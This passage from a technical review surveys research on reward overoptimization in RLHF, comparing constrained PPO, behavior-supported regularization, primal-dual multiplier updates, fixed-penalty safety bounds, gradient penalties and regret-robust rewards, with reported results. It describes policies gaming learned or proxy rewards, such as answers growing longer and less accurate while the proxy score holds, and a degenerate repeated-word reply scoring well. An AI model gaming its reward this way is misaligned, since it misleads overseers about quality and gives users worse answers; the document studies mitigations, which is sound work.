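With one reward and a fully flexible policy, the solution is the ordinary KL-penalized optimum with $\beta=1/\mu$, so a well-chosen $\beta$ can produce the same policy without the constraint. The constraint provides a way to set $\beta$ from a target reward and, when there are several rewards, to set their relative weights.

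### Results on the dialogue task

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached higher evaluation scores than the other methods over 128,000 training steps, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. μ-PPO had gone past the proxy point for intent, which may explain the difference. All-PPO did worse, probably because its objective rewards the policy for raising scores that its constraints cap, which made the multipliers swing back and forth. The comparison gave ordinary PPO a fair chance, since its reward weights were the best from ten tuning runs, the same number of runs that the search for proxy points used.

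The results were sensitive to the thresholds. Lowering them by 10% made the evaluation score rise faster at first but level off lower. Raising them by 10% also hurt performance, because the policy kept optimizing the rewards past the useful range at the expense of the KL term. When the researchers trained for three times as long with three seeds, ξ-PPO degraded less than PPO, although one of its runs became unstable after about twice the normal training time and its evaluation score fell.

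Finding the thresholds takes many runs, so the researchers also tried to find them in a single run. They used Nelder–Mead, a search method that needs no gradients. They kept three pairs of thresholds, trained the policy toward each, measured the evaluation score, and typically replaced the worst pair with its reflection through the midpoint of the other two. One run performed well and took 256,000 steps, while ten preliminary runs and a final one take about 1.4 million. But the range of achievable thresholds was small, so the starting pairs may already have included a good one.

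All of this requires access to the true reward, or a good substitute, during training. The same access is enough for early stopping. Constrained RLHF has an advantage over early stopping mainly when several rewards peak at different times, or when the policy can move back toward the reference without losing reward. It doesn't need many measurements, since the fitted surface kept its basic shape with 5 per run instead of 20.

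The evaluation score is a weaker part of the study. Moskovitz and colleagues chose the score's metrics to make overoptimization appear, not to model human preferences. In one sample conversation, a doctor tells a patient with a sore throat that an examination is needed. A reply that asks for a name and then repeats the word "Moth" scored 0.60, while the best reply, which asks about fever, scored 0.70. The experiment shows that the method can control two rewards and improve a third measure, but it provides little evidence about the quality of the conversation.

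### A test with a learned reward model

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tried ξ-PPO on a larger policy model, Alpaca-7B, using a single learned reward model instead of the two text metrics. They relabeled 30,000 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on the new labels. They estimated the proxy point from several unpenalized runs and used the most cautious estimate.

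The constraint kept the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold reward continued to change. Response lengths also varied unpredictably, and on this measure constrained PPO was the least stable of the methods they compared. Because their runs had relatively few updates, they clipped the multipliers instead of squashing them smoothly. Some of the instability may therefore be specific to their implementation.

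The drift in gold reward reflects a more basic problem, which is that many policies with the same average proxy reward can differ widely in true reward. A policy could keep its average score constant while its answers get longer and less accurate. A proxy point is therefore informative only about policies similar to those in the runs used to find it. Minimizing KL should in principle select one policy at the threshold, but a run that is still oscillating has not reached that policy.

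Dai and colleagues propose limiting the policy to responses that resemble the reward model's training data. They train the reward model to predict both the reward and the next token in those data. A token counts as unsupported if its predicted probability is below about 0.0001. When the policy produces an unsupported token, training gives the resulting text a very low estimated value, −15 in their experiments. Supported tokens keep their normal values, so the policy can move far from the reference as long as it produces supported tokens.

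The proxy reward model was more accurate on supported responses. In one run, it agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses and 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones. The gaps in two further runs were about 9 and 16 points. Behavior-supported training reached the highest gold reward with all three proxies. In a separate test with GPT-4o as judge, its final policy beat the initial model in 61.5% of comparisons, compared with 46.8% for the final policy from plain PPO.

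Behavior-supported training did less well when another group, Wang and colleagues, tested it with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy. It raised the gold reward by at most 0.96, compared with 1.20 for plain PPO. The method also does not correct errors on supported responses, and with an accuracy of 76%, many such errors remain.

### Keeping the multipliers stable

Constrained training is a game between the policy, which maximizes the objective, and the multipliers, which minimize it. The standard guarantees cover only the average of the policies produced during training, whereas developers deploy the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simple game in which one player chooses $x$ to maximize $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to minimize it. The solution is $x=y=0$, but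 simultaneous gradient steps of size $\alpha$ spiral away from it, and each step multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$.

Li and colleagues damp the rotation by anticipating the next update. In their language model experiment, the multiplier update replaces the current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t-g_{t-1}$, which extrapolates the latest change. For exact updates over all possible policies, they prove that the last policy approaches the optimum at a geometric rate. For neural networks, they prove convergence only to a region around the optimum, whose size depends on the errors in each update. The theorem also assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with some slack. Inequality constraints like those of μ-PPO can meet this condition, but the equality constraints of ξ-PPO cannot.

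In the experiment, on a 7-billion-parameter model with a helpfulness reward and a safety constraint, the new update did better than the standard method on both reward and safety. The researchers deliberately chose large step sizes that destabilize the standard method, so the result is evidence that the new update is more robust to poor settings, not that it outperforms a well-tuned baseline.

A simpler option is to use a fixed multiplier instead of a learned one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) caps a policy's average harmfulness and subtracts $\lambda$ times any excess over the cap. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, setting $\lambda=R_{\max}/\epsilon$ guarantees that the best policy exceeds the cap by at most $\epsilon$, because the penalty for a larger excess would outweigh any possible gain in reward. For example, with $R_{\max}=1$ and $\epsilon=0.05$,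 $\lambda$ must be at least 20. The guarantee applies to the optimal policy, which training may not find, and in practice Pandit and colleagues use a moderate $\lambda$ and keep a KL term. The same penalty could hold a proxy reward below its proxy point, though they didn't test that use.

### Beyond limits on optimization

Wang and colleagues object that distance limits and constrained RLHF still optimize the same flawed reward. Both reduce how much the policy exploits the reward's errors, but they can also block real improvement. Two methods from 2026 try to avoid this trade-off.

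Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward unchanged but steer the policy toward regions where it is more likely to be accurate. They replace the KL term with a penalty on the squared size of the gradient of the expected proxy reward $J$, so that training maximizes $J-\gamma\|\nabla J\|^2$. A large gradient means that small changes to the policy's parameters change the proxy reward sharply. If similar responses deserve similar rewards, a proxy that scores them very differently must be wrong about at least one of them, so flat regions should be safer. The researchers estimate the penalty's effect by computing the gradient twice, the second time after a small shift in the parameters, which adds little to the total cost because generating responses takes much longer. They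 also found that periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one, known as a reference reset, lowers the gradient. On the TL;DR summarization task, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% with a fixed KL penalty to 78.1%, and no KL coefficient matched them. The explicit gradient penalty did better than resets on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano compared the policies' answers with reference answers:

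| Win rate (%) | 0.5B model | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Reference resets with KL | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The gap was larger when a language model judged answers to grade-school math problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy ended with a true accuracy of 1.9% without a penalty, 55.5% with KL and 67.8% with the gradient penalty. The theory assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model's tokens are discrete. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a reward can be both flat and wrong, in which case their penalty could encourage reward hacking.

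Wang and colleagues instead change the reward signal. For each prompt, they assume that the true scores differ from the proxy scores by at most a total of $\delta$, and look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the reward a policy loses compared with the best policy for the true scores. If two responses have proxy scores of 1 and 0.6, a policy that simply maximizes the proxy score always gives the first. The robust policy gives it 90% of the time when $\delta=0.5$ and 60% when $\delta=2$. In training, the correction is a bonus for high-scoring responses that the policy rarely gives, and $\delta$ grows as the policy moves away from its starting point in KL. The gold reward rose by up to 1.43 points, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt. A standard robust method that maximizes the worst-case reward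 gained 0.79. None of the training objectives included a KL penalty, so the experiment does not show how the correction compares with one. The researchers also used the gold model to set the initial $\delta$ and tune other settings, so this method too needs some access to the true reward. Even with the correction, the gold reward can fall once the policy has drifted far enough.
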